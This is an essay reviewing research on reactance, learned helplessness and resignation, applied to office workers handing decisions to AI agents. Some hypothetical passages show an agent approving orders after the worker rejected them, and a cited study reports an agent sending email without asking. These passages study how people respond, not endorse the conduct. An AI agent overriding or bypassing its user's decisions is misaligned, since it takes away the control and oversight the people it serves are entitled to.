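# Reactance or resignation: how people respond when they lose freedom and control

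## What it means to lose freedom or control

Psychologists have studied how people respond to losing a choice since at least the 1950s, and their answers conflict. One line of work, which grew out of Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, suggests that people come to approve of what they cannot change. In 1966 the American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed nearly the opposite, that people who lose a freedom become motivated to get it back. He called this motivation reactance. In 1967 J. Bruce Overmier and Martin Seligman found that dogs given inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks that were avoidable, and psychologists soon applied the idea, known as learned helplessness, to people who stop trying. People may also often give decisions away because it is convenient, without feeling any loss.

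These accounts are relevant to a change now happening in ordinary work. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as sending email or placing orders rather than only answering questions, tend to take over decisions a few at a time, usually because that saves somebody effort. Many of the older experiments don't match this well, because the experimenter took something away all at once from a person or animal that had not asked for the change. It helps to be precise about what a person loses when an agent takes over decisions before asking how far the old findings apply.

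### Freedom and control

Suppose an office worker named Ruth sorts her own email, keeps her own calendar and approves purchases for her team. She has some freedoms in this job and some control over how things turn out, and she could lose one without losing the other.

In reactance theory, a freedom is a belief about what one can do. Stephen Worchel, in the encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory*, describes free behaviours as those that people believe they can engage in now or in the future. The definition in *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* also covers how and when the person acts, so Ruth's freedom over her calendar includes declining a meeting by phone next Tuesday. Rosenberg, Coulson, Falco and colleagues (2026), in the handbook chapter *Don't Tread on Me*, add that the person has to know of the freedom and feel capable of using it. A colleague who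 joins after an agent has taken over purchase approvals may never have believed that approving purchases was up to him. If so, he has not lost a freedom under this definition, although Ruth has.

Rosenberg and colleagues also distinguish eliminating a freedom from threatening it. The company eliminates Ruth's freedom if it removes the "approve" button from her screen, whereas her manager only threatens it if he writes that staff should normally follow the agent's recommendation. Even a favour can threaten a person's freedom if it leaves them feeling pressed to return it.

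Control concerns outcomes. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, gave it a formal definition. Take some response R, such as clicking "approve", and some outcome O, such as the order going through. A person has control over the outcome if and only if

p(O | R) ≠ p(O | not R),

that is, if the outcome is more likely, or less likely, when the person makes the response than when they do not. If the two probabilities are equal for every response open to the person, the outcome is uncontrollable. Suppose that orders go through 95% of the time when Ruth approves them and 5% of the time when she does not. She has a great deal of control. Now suppose that an agent reviews every order after her and 90% go through whatever she clicked. The button is still there and she has no control over the result.

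That is objective control, and Ruth might not notice that she has lost it. Skinner's *A guide to constructs of control* (1996) sorts more than 100 terms that psychologists had used in this area, and one of its two basic distinctions is between objective and subjective control. Perceived control is the belief that one's own actions affect the outcome. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* splits it into contingency (whether anyone's actions can change the outcome) and competence (whether one's own can). Ruth could be sure that a careful reader can catch a bad order but doubt that she still can.

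The standard example of freedom without control comes from a television game show. Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022), in *Choice freedom*, describe a contestant who may pick any of several doors, with perhaps a car behind one and a goat behind another. The contestant chooses freely but can't control whether they get the car, because the doors hide the prizes. Botti and McGill tested a version of this in an earlier experiment. Participants either chose an option or someone else gave them the same option, after they read information that did or did not let them tell the options apart in quality. Choosing made people more satisfied only when they could see a difference between the options.

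A person can just as easily have control without much freedom. If Ruth's manager orders her to process every purchase herself, on a fixed form, by Friday, she can't choose whether or how to do the work, but what the team receives still depends on her.

People can also keep a freedom while gradually losing the control that went with it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues, in which participants worked on fraction problems and reading-comprehension passages with an AI assistant until the experimenters withdrew it without warning. On the fractions, they then solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant, and they gave up on more of them. They were still free to do fractions but were less able to get the answers right, at least for a while. Some of the drop may reflect annoyance at losing the tool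 rather than lost skill. The paper treats delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the person seldom needs the displaced skill in situations that matter, and neither condition held in the trials.

People who hand over a decision may still feel in control. Botti and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, argue that people should keep sensing a link between their actions and the outcome if they freely chose to let a well-meaning proxy act for them. This argument is theoretical, and it concerns the feeling of control, not whether the proxy still does what the person would want.

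### Five responses that can look the same

Suppose an agent has handled purchase approvals for six months and Ruth has never overruled it. Her manager takes this as a sign that she is happy. She may be, but her silence could also reflect quite different states of mind, and what she would do next depends on which one it is.

Reactance should produce active resistance, which is usually the easiest response to spot. Ruth, for example, complains, overrides the agent or works around it. Resistance can also be indirect. Rosenberg and colleagues note that people may express reactance by encouraging others to do what they themselves no longer can, or by criticizing whoever imposed the restriction. A worker might never touch the approval queue but show every new colleague how to bypass it.

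Resignation means accepting an unwanted loss because resisting seems useless. Its best-documented modern form concerns personal data. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow use the term for people who want control over what companies know about them but feel unable to have it, and they regard this response as rational. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026), a study that followed 31 Chinese smartphone users over a decade, found that resignation built up in stages. Users first accepted app permissions as necessary for the phone to work, then grew wary of tracking, and finally gave up as AI-driven profiling came to feel hard to escape. The study describes the end state as "not indifference but exhaustion", though the two could easily look the same to someone who saw only that users tapped "allow".

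Learned helplessness goes further than resignation, because the passivity that follows uncontrollable bad events carries over to situations the person could control. If Ruth were helpless in this sense, she would also stop contesting the holiday rota, even though her manager would happily change it if she asked. Psychologists do not always distinguish the two. Rosenberg and colleagues, for instance, describe learned helplessness as eventually accepting that one cannot restore the freedom, and do not mention other situations. The narrower sense is more useful here, because the spread to other situations is the alarming part of the claim, and because Maier and Seligman's evidence for it comes from testing subjects in a new situation where escape is possible. In *From helplessness to controllability* (2023), Baratta, Seligman and Maier still accept the effect but reverse the explanation. They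 now think that prolonged bad events produce the passivity by themselves, and that having control prevents it.

When people rationalize a loss, they change their opinion but do not undo the loss. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, use the word for a range of mental processes that make something seem more palatable. If Ruth rationalized the handover, she would see the agent as an improvement, or decide that approving purchases was never an interesting part of the job, and she would hold these views more strongly than she did before.

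Contented delegation involves no such shift. Delegation means letting another person or a system make or carry out a decision one could have made oneself, and the contented delegator does it because she prefers the result. Ruth wanted the afternoon back, got it, and would delegate again.

Whether people who hand over personal data are seen as making a trade or as resigned has political consequences. According to a summary in the journal Policy & Internet, advertisers and retailers have argued against regulation on the grounds that these people are informed consumers making a deliberate trade. In an article in the same journal, Draper disputes this and argues that much of what looks like a bargain may be resignation.

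Not everyone fits neatly into one of the five. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes 20 students who gave a general-purpose AI agent five tasks, one of which involved email. Most rated the email it wrote as adequate or good, but all 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of that task, and many regretted that the agent had acted without asking, a combination the study labels "delegation regret". They had chosen to delegate, but they still objected to losing the final say. This small study of students trying out a tool cannot show whether the regret would last or lead anyone to stop using the agent.

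### What a researcher would have to measure

Three kinds of measurement together separate the five responses, though none is enough alone: the person's attitude to the handover, the effort they put into reversing it, and what they do when a way out appears.

| Response | Attitude to the handover | Effort to reverse it | When a way out appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active resistance | Dislikes it, often angrily | High | Takes it at once |
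| Resignation | Dislikes it | Low | Takes it, once convinced that it works |
| Learned helplessness | Dislikes it | Low, here and in other tasks | Often misses it or does not try |
| Rationalization | Approves more than before | Low | Probably leaves it |
| Contented delegation | Approved from the start | Low | Leaves it while the service is good |

Attitude is the easiest response to measure and the easiest to misread. Researchers who study reactance commonly ask about anger and negative thoughts, but a resigned person who is still angry would report these too. Approval measured only after the change cannot separate people who have rationalized it from people who are content with it, since both say they like the new arrangement. Researchers therefore need a baseline, which Laurin and colleagues supplied with a control group. In one study, they asked people how much they would support lower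 city speed limits and how much the limits would annoy them. They compared people who had read that the government was bringing the limits in with people who had read only the safety argument. In another study, they measured how much people valued the freedom itself by asking how important it was to them to use a phone while driving.

Even with a baseline, it can be hard to tell rationalization from a reasonable change of mind in a real handover. Ruth may approve of the agent more after six months simply because she has seen it work well. One check would be to vary what Laurin and colleagues call absoluteness, meaning how complete, certain and permanent a restriction seems. If the company announces that the arrangement might end, an opinion based on the agent's performance should stay the same, but one that Ruth formed to live with something unavoidable may well change, because she no longer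 needs it.

Measuring effort separates people who resist from everyone else but does little more. How people respond to a chance to regain control is more informative. Suppose the company adds a working switch that returns approvals to Ruth. If she is resigned, she has wanted this all along and needs only to believe that the switch works. If she is helpless, she may never press it, and pressing it once may not be enough to teach her that it works. Maier and Seligman report that subjects who have been through uncontrollable events often have trouble learning that a response worked even when it did. To be confident that she is helpless, the researcher would also have to see her give up early on something unrelated to the agent. That test takes the most work, but without it "learned helplessness" is often only a stronger term for resignation.

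### One handover in four versions

Suppose an AI agent takes over all three of Ruth's tasks: sorting her email, running her calendar and approving purchases. A handover is imposed if the people affected did not ask for it, and chosen if the person started or accepted it and could have declined. Either kind can be sudden or gradual.

- **Imposed and sudden.** On a Monday morning head office announces that the agent now does all three jobs for everyone in Ruth's grade.
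- **Imposed and gradual.** Over eighteen months the company switches on one feature after another, first a filter for newsletters, later automatic replies to meeting requests, and eventually approval of small and then larger orders. At no point does anyone ask Ruth.
- **Chosen and sudden.** Ruth sees a colleague using the agent, signs up for it on a Friday afternoon and gives it all three jobs before she goes home.
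- **Chosen and gradual.** Ruth lets the agent file newsletters. It does this well, so she lets it accept routine meetings, then approve orders under $50, then under $500. Each step is a small one and she agrees to every one of them.

After two years, the agent does the same work in all four versions, and Ruth makes the same few decisions. In each version, she can ask for the work back, but nobody has told her how likely she is to get it.

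Reactance theory predicts that Ruth will push back, most strongly in the version where the handover is imposed and sudden, because there it is clearest that someone took something from her. The learned helplessness account predicts that she will object at first, then stop when objecting changes nothing, and possibly stop objecting to other things as well. The rationalization account predicts that once the handover looks final, she will think better of the agent and care less about the work it took over. The fourth view predicts that she will feel no loss if the handover is convenient, especially if she chose it, so she will have nothing to resist or rationalize.

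## The case for pushback: reactance theory

Jack Brehm set out reactance theory in his 1966 book, *A Theory of Psychological Reactance*, and he and Sharon Brehm restated it in 1981. Rosenberg and colleagues note in *Don't Tread on Me* that people can become motivated to restore even a freedom they don't particularly want.

The theory is narrower than the everyday idea that people resent being controlled. According to *New Directions in Reactance Research* (2015), the editorial of a journal's special issue, it holds that people believe they have certain specific freedoms, not that they see themselves as free in all situations. Ruth, the office worker, may believe that she is free to reject a purchase order but never have thought that she could choose the supplier. In the theory's sense, an agent would then take a freedom from her if it started approving orders, but not if it started choosing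 suppliers.

### From a freedom to a reaction

Researchers usually divide the process into four steps. First, a person believes they have a freedom, which may be one they have never used.

Second, something threatens or eliminates that freedom. A ban is the clearest example, but advice can also do it. In the 1970s, experimenters found signs of reactance even when people merely made a decision or publicly committed to a position, presumably because doing so closes off the alternatives.

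Brehm even argued that people can react against an instruction to do what they already wanted to do. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, retell his example of Mr Smith, who often plays golf on Sunday afternoons but sometimes potters in his workshop instead. One Sunday Mrs Smith tells him he has to play golf, because she needs him out of the house. Mr Smith now wants to play golf much less, and would most like to be in his workshop. If Brehm was right, an agent could approve exactly the orders that Ruth would have approved and still provoke her, because she can no longer decide differently.

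Third, the threat arouses reactance, which Brehm thought of as a motivational state, a little like hunger.

Fourth, the person tries to restore the freedom. The most direct way is to do the forbidden thing. Psychologists call it a boomerang effect when pressure increases the behaviour it was supposed to reduce. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which underage college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21, though one finding about one group does not show that bans usually backfire. People may also criticize whoever took the option away, want it more, or settle for watching others enjoy it, as an underage student might by watching friends drink.

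Reactance may be too weak to produce defiance. In their 1968 paper *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, John Sensenig and Brehm suggested that it often only weakens the influence that provoked it. A message that would have fully persuaded someone might only half persuade them. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a person who complies without enthusiasm could be reacting or could be unimpressed.

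### What makes the reaction stronger

Reactance should be stronger the more firmly a person expected to have the freedom, the more important it was to them, the larger the share of their freedoms under threat, and the more severe the threat. Researchers have tested some of these predictions far more than others.

Severity has the most support. In the standard experiment, some people read a message with words like "must" and "should", and others read similar advice with words like "perhaps" and "maybe". The forceful version arouses more reactance across many topics. In a 1991 experiment by Bensley and Wu, it also led college students to drink more alcohol than the gentle version did. People also resist more when they think somebody is trying to persuade them.

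An experiment in 1970 gave initial support to the idea that people feel more reactance when they lose a larger share of their freedoms, but another in 1975 did not, and there has been little work since. Brehm also expected a freedom to be more important, and its loss to provoke a stronger reaction, when nothing else could meet the same need. Taking a favourite food from a hungry person, for example, should matter more if there is nothing else to eat. Few researchers have tested this.

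A single threat can also imply others to come. If the agent takes over orders under $50, Ruth may conclude that the larger ones will follow. *Promotion Reactance* (Kivetz, 2005) cites a 1974 experiment in which threats with implications for future freedoms aroused more reactance than isolated ones. But *The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms* (Eyres, 1974) reports two experiments using Sensenig and Brehm's method, and the main analysis did not support their claim. *Reactance as a result of repeated threats* (Archer, 1976), a thesis that Brehm supervised, also points out that the original theory did not cover what happens when one threat follows another. That is a significant gap if decisions pass to a system in small steps.

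Whether a restriction feels personal also seems to matter. Fitzsimons and Lehmann report that Brehm found more reactance when people thought a restriction was aimed at them, as with an order from a superior, than when it was impersonal, as when a shop runs out of a flavour of ice cream. A software update that changes everyone's permissions seems closer to an impersonal restriction.

Still, impersonal losses do provoke people. In earlier research by Fitzsimons, shoppers who found their favourite option out of stock became 53% more likely to switch shops on their next visit. Some may just have wanted a shop that stocked the product, but the increase was 24% even when the missing item was the last one they would have considered.

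### What the experiments found

*The Attractiveness of an Eliminated Choice Alternative* (Brehm, Stires, Sensenig and Shaban, 1966) reports the best-known early experiment. Students rated several records, expecting to choose one to keep. The experimenters then made one record unavailable and had the students rate the records again. They now rated the missing record as more attractive than before.

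A simpler explanation, which psychologists call commodity theory, is that people value scarce things whether or not they ever felt free to have them. *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (1975) discusses Brehm's findings alongside this theory and mentions an experiment in which people valued nylon stockings more when they were scarce. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, complained that laboratory experiments of this type did not take away any freedom the students cared about, and that the students might have guessed what the experimenter wanted to see.

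In *Physical Barriers and Psychological Reactance*, Sharon Brehm and Marsha Weinraub (1977) let two-year-olds into a room with two attractive toys, one of them behind a transparent barrier. When the barrier was low enough to reach over, boys showed no preference between the toys. When they had to walk around a taller barrier, they went for the toy behind it and touched it about three times as fast as the other one. Girls did not show the same pattern. The experiment suggests that boys, at least, can want a blocked object without a sophisticated idea of their rights, but a plastic screen in a playroom is very different from losing control over a decision one has made for years.

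Mazis looked for reactance outside the laboratory. On 1 January 1972, Dade County in Florida, which includes Miami, banned the sale, possession and use of laundry detergents containing phosphates to reduce water pollution. Seven to nine weeks later, his interviewers questioned 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, where there was no ban. To keep the groups similar, Mazis included only white, English-speaking, middle-income mothers who lived in single-family homes and had mostly used phosphate brands over the previous six months.

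The women rated the phosphate detergent they had used most on seven qualities, from 1 (poor) to 11 (absolutely perfect). Miami women gave higher average ratings on all seven, including 8.00 against 6.96 for removing stains and 8.68 against 8.27 for whiteness. They also agreed less strongly that the government should play an important role in protecting water from pollution.

Reactance theory predicts this, but there is another explanation. The Miami women had spent weeks using different detergents. If these cleaned less well, the old ones would look better even to women who felt no urge to regain a freedom. Mazis acknowledged this and put more weight on a comparison within Miami. One large manufacturer had quickly reformulated all its brands without phosphates, so its customers could keep buying the same brand. Customers of slower manufacturers also got a new product, but they had to switch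 brands.

| | Had to switch brand (44 women) | Kept their brand name (23 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the new detergent for removing stains | 6.14 | 7.41 |
| Used more detergent per wash than before | 32% | 4% |
| Thought the new detergent cost more to use | 71% | 30% |

The women who lost more thought worse of the replacement, but the two groups rated the banned detergents almost identically, though the record experiment might lead a reader to expect a difference. Mazis suspected that the ratings were so close partly because the old detergents already scored about 8 out of 11, which left little room for higher ratings.

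This comparison has problems too. Mazis did not assign the women to the two groups, and the quick manufacturer may have made a better detergent. He found no significant difference between the brands without phosphates, but a sample of 67 women could easily be too small to detect one. Some households also smuggled detergent in from neighbouring counties or hoarded it before the deadline. They seem to have been restoring a freedom directly, but Mazis made no prediction about them because they may already have been unusually fond of phosphates.

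The women who kept their brand name had also lost the phosphate detergent, but they seem to have minded less because less appeared to have changed. The uncomfortable implication, if the result is right, is that a company might avoid reactance by leaving Ruth's approval screen unchanged while the agent made the decisions behind it.

Fitzsimons and Lehmann studied a milder threat, unsolicited advice. They were interested in the recommendation software that online shops had begun to use, but the experts in their experiments were magazines. In the second of four experiments, 90 students compared four granola bars, one of which was tasty and fairly low in calories. They then read that *Health and Fitness* magazine either strongly recommended that bar or strongly recommended against it. Half the groups believed they might receive the bar they chose. The others believed any bar they received would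 be picked at random, a manipulation similar to one Brehm had used. The table gives the share of each group that chose the good bar.

| | Magazine recommended it | Magazine recommended against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to receive the bar they chose | 65.2% | 95.0% |
| Expected to receive a random bar | 75.0% | 44.4% |

Students whose choice had no consequences moved toward the magazine's advice, while those who thought they had a real choice moved away from it. The latter also found the decision harder and less satisfying than the other groups, yet were the most confident that they had chosen correctly (9.50 out of 10). The advice was the same in both rows, so the difference must come from what the students expected to be able to do. This is the clearest evidence here that people must expect a freedom before they show reactance.

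People also differ in how easily they react. In the third and fourth experiments, students filled in a questionnaire on how much they dislike being restricted. After the magazine advised against the good granola bar, 79.3% of the more reactant half chose it, compared with 35.7% of the others. In the same test with cars, the figures were 92.0% and roughly 50%. So some participants pushed back, while the rest tended to follow the advice or ignore it.

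I would not read too much into the exact sizes of these effects. The participants were all students at one university, and the groups were small. None of the four experiments included people who received no recommendation, so the figures compare advice in favour of an option with advice against it. The choices were also minor and made within minutes. But later research supports the broader point that it matters whether people want the advice. In *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes*, people judged unsolicited advice to be less useful and were less likely to act on it.

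A reward can also feel like pressure. Kivetz asked travellers at an airport and a train station about a programme that would reward them for reviewing either 30 songs or 30 films. They could choose three music CDs or three film DVDs as their reward. When the programme involved reviewing songs, 56% chose the CDs, compared with 19% when it involved films. Kivetz argues that people pick a reward that matches the work because it lets them feel they would have done the work anyway. In a second study, the share of people choosing each reward depended on whether the programme required them to buy books or CDs. The difference was 67 percentage points among people who scored high on reactance and 24 points among those who scored low.

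These people still took the reward. If Kivetz is right, someone who dislikes being steered by a convenient offer may accept it anyway and look for a small way to make it feel like their own idea. An observer would find it very hard to tell that person from someone who was content.

### Measuring the reaction

For decades, researchers did not measure reactance itself, because Brehm thought that it could not be measured. Instead, they inferred the motive from its effects, such as a boomerang or the growing appeal of a lost option. With this approach, almost any stubborn behaviour can count as evidence of reactance. *New Directions in Reactance Research* acknowledges that applied researchers often bring in reactance only to explain results they already have.

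In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen offered a direct measure of reactance. They asked people who had read a persuasive message how angry it made them and what they had thought while reading it, then counted the thoughts that argued against the message. They tested four models, in which reactance was only anger, only counter-arguments, both working separately, or both so closely mixed that they amount to a single state. The last model fitted best, and researchers now call it the intertwined model.

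A 2013 meta-analysis by Stephen Rains, which pooled the results of many studies, supported the intertwined model. Rains also recommended testing the steps in order, in which a person perceives a threat to their freedom, then becomes angry and argues back in their head, and then changes their attitude or intentions. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) tested the theory's two-step process in an online experiment on advice with 955 participants, and the process did better than the logical alternatives.

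This is good evidence about what reactance consists of when a message provokes it, but much weaker evidence about how often people fight to recover a freedom they have actually lost. In most of the studies behind the measure, people read something, often about their health, and then answer questions. In a handover to an AI agent, Ruth might never receive a message she could argue with, because the approvals would simply stop arriving.

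Some newer measures might work in a wider range of situations. The Salzburg State Reactance Scale, published in 2015, uses ten questions about a person's feelings, hostile intentions and negative evaluations, and its developers designed it for many situations, not only persuasion. Researchers have also recorded heart rates, and found that people reacted physically at once when their own freedom was threatened, but later when they learned of a threat to someone else's.

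However, none of these instruments shows directly that a person is motivated to regain the freedom. Schumpe and Leander (2025) say in *Rebels for a Reason* that this motivation is central to the theory but remains largely an assumption, because attempts to measure reactance have mostly captured feelings and thoughts.

### How well the theory holds up

Rosenberg and colleagues regard reactance theory as a vital framework after almost sixty years, and its basic prediction, that people who feel pushed often push back in some way, has survived many tests. It is less clear why they do so. Steindl, Jonas and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research since 2006 in *Understanding Psychological Reactance* and found that many issues remained unclear. Schumpe and Leander add that the theory still has no general account of the process that produces reactance.

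Schumpe and Leander's own proposal concerns how people connect actions with goals. The worse ice cream seems for a diet, the more strongly a dieter connects it with pleasure, and so the better it seems as a way of getting pleasure. A prohibition might make an action attractive in the same way, by setting it against another goal that the person holds, such as obeying the rules. If so, people should react less when they have another way of reaching the goal that the prohibited action serves. In Ruth's case, a company might give her some other decision to make in place of the purchase approvals. This explanation is still tentative, and they support it largely with evidence on risky behaviour and political violence.

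Recent experiments have mostly found limits to the effect. In a 2024 study, people reported more reactance to a message that called COVID-19 vaccination mandatory than to one that called it voluntary, but only if they were already prone to reactance. In 2021 Rosenberg and Siegel found that people reacted most strongly to a controlling message when they had felt safe and certain before reading it. Among those who felt uncertain, a controlling message aroused no more reactance than a supportive one. If this holds more widely, workers who are anxious about their jobs may resist an agent less than workers who feel secure, even though the anxious workers have more to lose.

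There is little evidence on how long reactance lasts. A study in the 2015 special issue asked people to eat more fruit and vegetables for a week and found that their reactance was just as strong a week later and affected attitudes, intentions and behaviour up to four months later. Mazis found signs of reactance about two months after the detergent ban, but listed its permanence as a question for future research. Handovers to automated systems can take years, so this evidence covers only the beginning of that period.

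The theory is also weak on repeated threats. In 2025 Siegel and Rosenberg proposed that two threats in close succession can make people more sensitive to later ones, provided the first arouses reactance that has not faded by the second. This may describe a badly managed rollout quite well, but it is less clear what it means for a handover so gentle that the first step annoys nobody.

### Holding the freedom and noticing the threat

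For automated decisions, I think the first two steps of the theory matter most. If Ruth never believed that a decision was hers, or doesn't see that anything threatens it, nothing will arouse reactance. She has to at least suspect a constraint, though Fitzsimons and Lehmann point out that suspicion without proof may be enough.

Many automated handovers do not meet all of these conditions. Ruth's new colleague was never free to approve purchases, and even an experienced employee may have approved thousands without thinking of it as a freedom, just as people rarely think of choosing their route to work as a freedom until a road closes. When the system offers a suggestion that is easy to accept, a person may feel helped rather than pressured, even if they stop making the decision themselves within a month.

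A company can also make a threat to freedom less noticeable without making it smaller. According to research described by Rosenberg and colleagues, ending a message with a reminder such as "but you are free to refuse" can lower reactance and increase compliance. The reminder does not always work, and it can backfire if the message was already gentle. An "opt out at any time" notice on an AI agent resembles these reminders. It might reassure Ruth because she really can opt out, or it might keep her from noticing how seldom anyone does.

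The theory's strongest prediction for automated decisions is therefore that people will be motivated to take back a decision if they firmly believe it is theirs, care about it, and see a system taking it from them, even if the system decides well and saves them time. The motivation should be stronger if the system takes a larger share of their decisions, if losing one decision suggests that others will follow, or if the change comes as an order. How final the change seems also matters, and research on rationalization addresses this more directly.

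This prediction implies that good service does not cancel out the threat, unlike the view that people feel no loss when a handover is convenient. The theory predicts that Ruth, like Mr Smith, will resist an agent that does exactly what she would have done if she sees it as taking the choice away.

The theory also suggests when a gradual, convenient handover might provoke people. Suppose Ruth has let the agent approve more and more orders over two years, and nothing has bothered her. One day she tries to reject a $400 order and finds that it has already gone through. If she still thinks of the decision as hers, she may now perceive a threat for the first time, and reactance theory predicts that she will push back then, long after the handover. If she has come to think of approvals as the agent's job, the theory predicts that she won't push back.

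## The case for giving up: learned helplessness

Suppose Ruth does push back when the $400 order goes through without her. She clicks "reject" on the next order, but the agent approves it anyway. She writes to the help desk and gets an automatic reply. If this continues, the learned helplessness account predicts that she will give up on controlling the agent, and perhaps on other things too. The first evidence for this account came from experiments on dogs.

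### The triadic design

Overmier and Seligman's dogs failed to escape avoidable shocks after a series of inescapable ones. This result alone does not show that lack of control caused the failure, because the earlier shocks might have hurt or exhausted the dogs. Seligman and Steven Maier separated these possibilities in 1967 with a method called the triadic design.

The experiment used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group lay in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their nose. The experimenters "yoked" each of these dogs to a partner in a second group. The yoked dog's shocks began and ended with its partner's, so both dogs received identical shocks, but nothing the yoked dog did affected them. The third group received no shocks.

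A day later every dog went into a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier, and could end the shock by jumping the barrier. The escape group and the dogs that had received no shocks learned to jump readily, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped. Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs failed because they had had no control over the earlier shocks, not because of the shocks themselves.

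The yoked dogs were physically able to jump. Maier and Seligman report in their 1976 review that, between shocks, helpless dogs occasionally jumped the barrier, and that dogs which had sat through shock after shock often leapt across when someone opened the door at the end of the session. About two thirds of the roughly 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969 became helpless, and the rest seemed completely normal.

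Earlier experience of control also protected dogs against helplessness, an effect Seligman and Maier called immunization. They gave some dogs ten trials in the shuttle box, where jumping let them escape the shock, before exposing them to inescapable shocks. These dogs escaped normally afterwards.

Curing a dog that was already helpless took much more work. About a third of the helpless dogs jumped the barrier once and ended the shock, but then went back to sitting through it. In another experiment, the researchers dragged three chronically helpless dogs back and forth across the box on leashes, so that each crossing ended the shock. The dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 of these crossings before they began to move on their own. All three then recovered completely, and the recovery lasted.

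### The original explanation

Maier and Seligman explained these results with the definition of control that compares p(O | R) with p(O | not R). A yoked dog may turn its head just as the shock stops, but on other trials the shock continues after the dog turns its head, or stops when it has not moved. Over many trials, the dog learns that the shock is equally likely to end whatever it does, and it expects the same in the future.

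In 1967 this claim contradicted the dominant view that an animal learned only from what followed its responses. On that view, an animal could not tell a response that caused an outcome from one that merely happened shortly before it. Maier and Seligman argued that animals also keep track of what happens when they do nothing.

On their account, the expectation makes the dog less motivated to try, because part of the motive is the belief that trying might work. It also makes the dog slower to learn from success, because many of its earlier responses seemed to work but turned out to be coincidences. The slower learning would explain why a helpless dog often learned nothing from one successful jump.

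The account also implies that what people believe about their control can matter more than the control they have. David Glass and Jerome Singer played students an unpleasant mixture of voices and office machines. Some students were told that a button would stop the noise, but that the experimenters would prefer them not to use it. Nobody pressed it, and it gave them no real control, but they did as well on later tasks as students who could turn off the noise. Similarly, in *Perceived control as a resilience factor*, participants who believed they had some control over an uncontrollable task reported less helplessness than those who did not.

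### Experiments with people

Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, applied the triadic design to 96 students at the University of Pennsylvania to test whether helplessness would carry over between dissimilar tasks. If it did, that would also answer critics who thought the yoked dogs had merely learned a bodily habit, such as keeping still, that interfered with jumping.

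The students began with one of two tasks. In one, they heard 45 bursts of a loud tone. Some could end each burst by pressing a button four times, others heard the same tones but had a button that did nothing, and a control group just listened. In the other task, they had to work out which feature of a pattern, such as its colour or border, the experimenter had chosen as correct. Some got solvable problems. For others, the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" in a fixed order regardless of their answers, and told them that each final answer was wrong.

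Next, the students either tried to stop another tone by sliding a knob or tried to solve 20 anagrams, all with their letters scrambled in the same order. Each of the four combinations was a separate experiment with 24 students, eight per group.

| First task | Second task | How the students without control did |
|---|---|---|
| Inescapable tone | Escaping a tone | Worse than both other groups |
| Three unsolvable problems | Escaping a tone | Worse than both other groups |
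| Inescapable tone | Anagrams | Solved fewer, but were not significantly slower to spot the pattern |
| Three unsolvable problems | Anagrams | No significant difference |
| Four unsolvable problems (repeat of the previous row) | Anagrams | Worse than both other groups |

Three of the four original experiments worked, and the other did so only after Hiroto and Seligman added another unsolvable problem and ran it again. In the abstract, they report finding helplessness in all four, which is generous. Still, it is hard to see how a bodily habit learned from a useless button could stop somebody from solving an anagram, so the results count against the critics' explanation.

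It is less clear that the students had given up. Those without control found the first task more frustrating than those with control (4.5 against 2.2 on a seven-point scale), but said they had tried just as hard on both tasks. On average, they only half believed that the first task was impossible. Some may have been embarrassed to admit that they stopped trying. Or they may have kept trying but been slower to notice what worked, as the theory also predicts. In a separate experiment with electric shocks, 60% of the students who sat through the shocks said they had no control, so there was no point in trying.

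Hiroto and Seligman also acknowledged that the students saw both tasks as parts of one experiment, so a student who had just been given a rigged task had some reason to suspect that the next was rigged too. Nobody checked whether the effect carried over outside the laboratory, which is the question that matters most in Ruth's case.

### The reversal

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) used research on the brain to reverse their original theory. They concluded that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events, not something animals learn. Animals instead learn that they have control, which overrides the passivity. Baratta and colleagues (2023) set out the evidence in more detail.

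The triadic design could not have revealed this mistake. Animals do well after no shocks or controllable shocks and badly after uncontrollable ones. That pattern fits the original theory, in which uncontrollable shocks do the harm, but it fits equally well if all prolonged shocks do harm and control cancels it. In 1967 Maier and Seligman did not consider the second possibility.

Later experiments, mostly on male rats, could distinguish between the two. In the standard version, one rat can end shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, and its yoked partner cannot. The shocks activate the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem. These cells release serotonin elsewhere in the brain, which increases fear and inhibits escape. The signals that excite the cluster are equally strong whether or not the rat has control. When the rat has control, part of the prefrontal cortex detects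 that turning the wheel works and inhibits the cluster.

Experimenters then switched this circuit off and on. When they silenced the prefrontal cortex in rats that had control, the rats still learned to turn the wheel, but later behaved as if they had never had control. When they activated it in rats that had no control, the rats later escaped normally. This is strong evidence for the new account in male rats, because the experimenters changed the proposed cause directly and the behaviour changed with it.

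The new account also explains immunization, since control seems to leave a lasting change in the circuit. Rats that had control over shocks in adolescence were still protected 56 days later. A week after controlling shocks, rats also competed harder for a warm spot on a cold cage floor than even rats that had never been shocked. If people are similar, those who have controlled something unpleasant may persist longer in their next dispute.

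Control did not protect female rats, even though they learned to turn the wheel as well as males did. They tended to learn it as a habit, an automatic response to a cue, rather than by tracking whether the action worked. When researchers pushed them to track results, control protected them too. Baratta and colleagues say that nobody knows whether something similar happens in humans. If it does, an employee who has clicked "approve" automatically for years may have gained little protection from doing so, whatever their sex.

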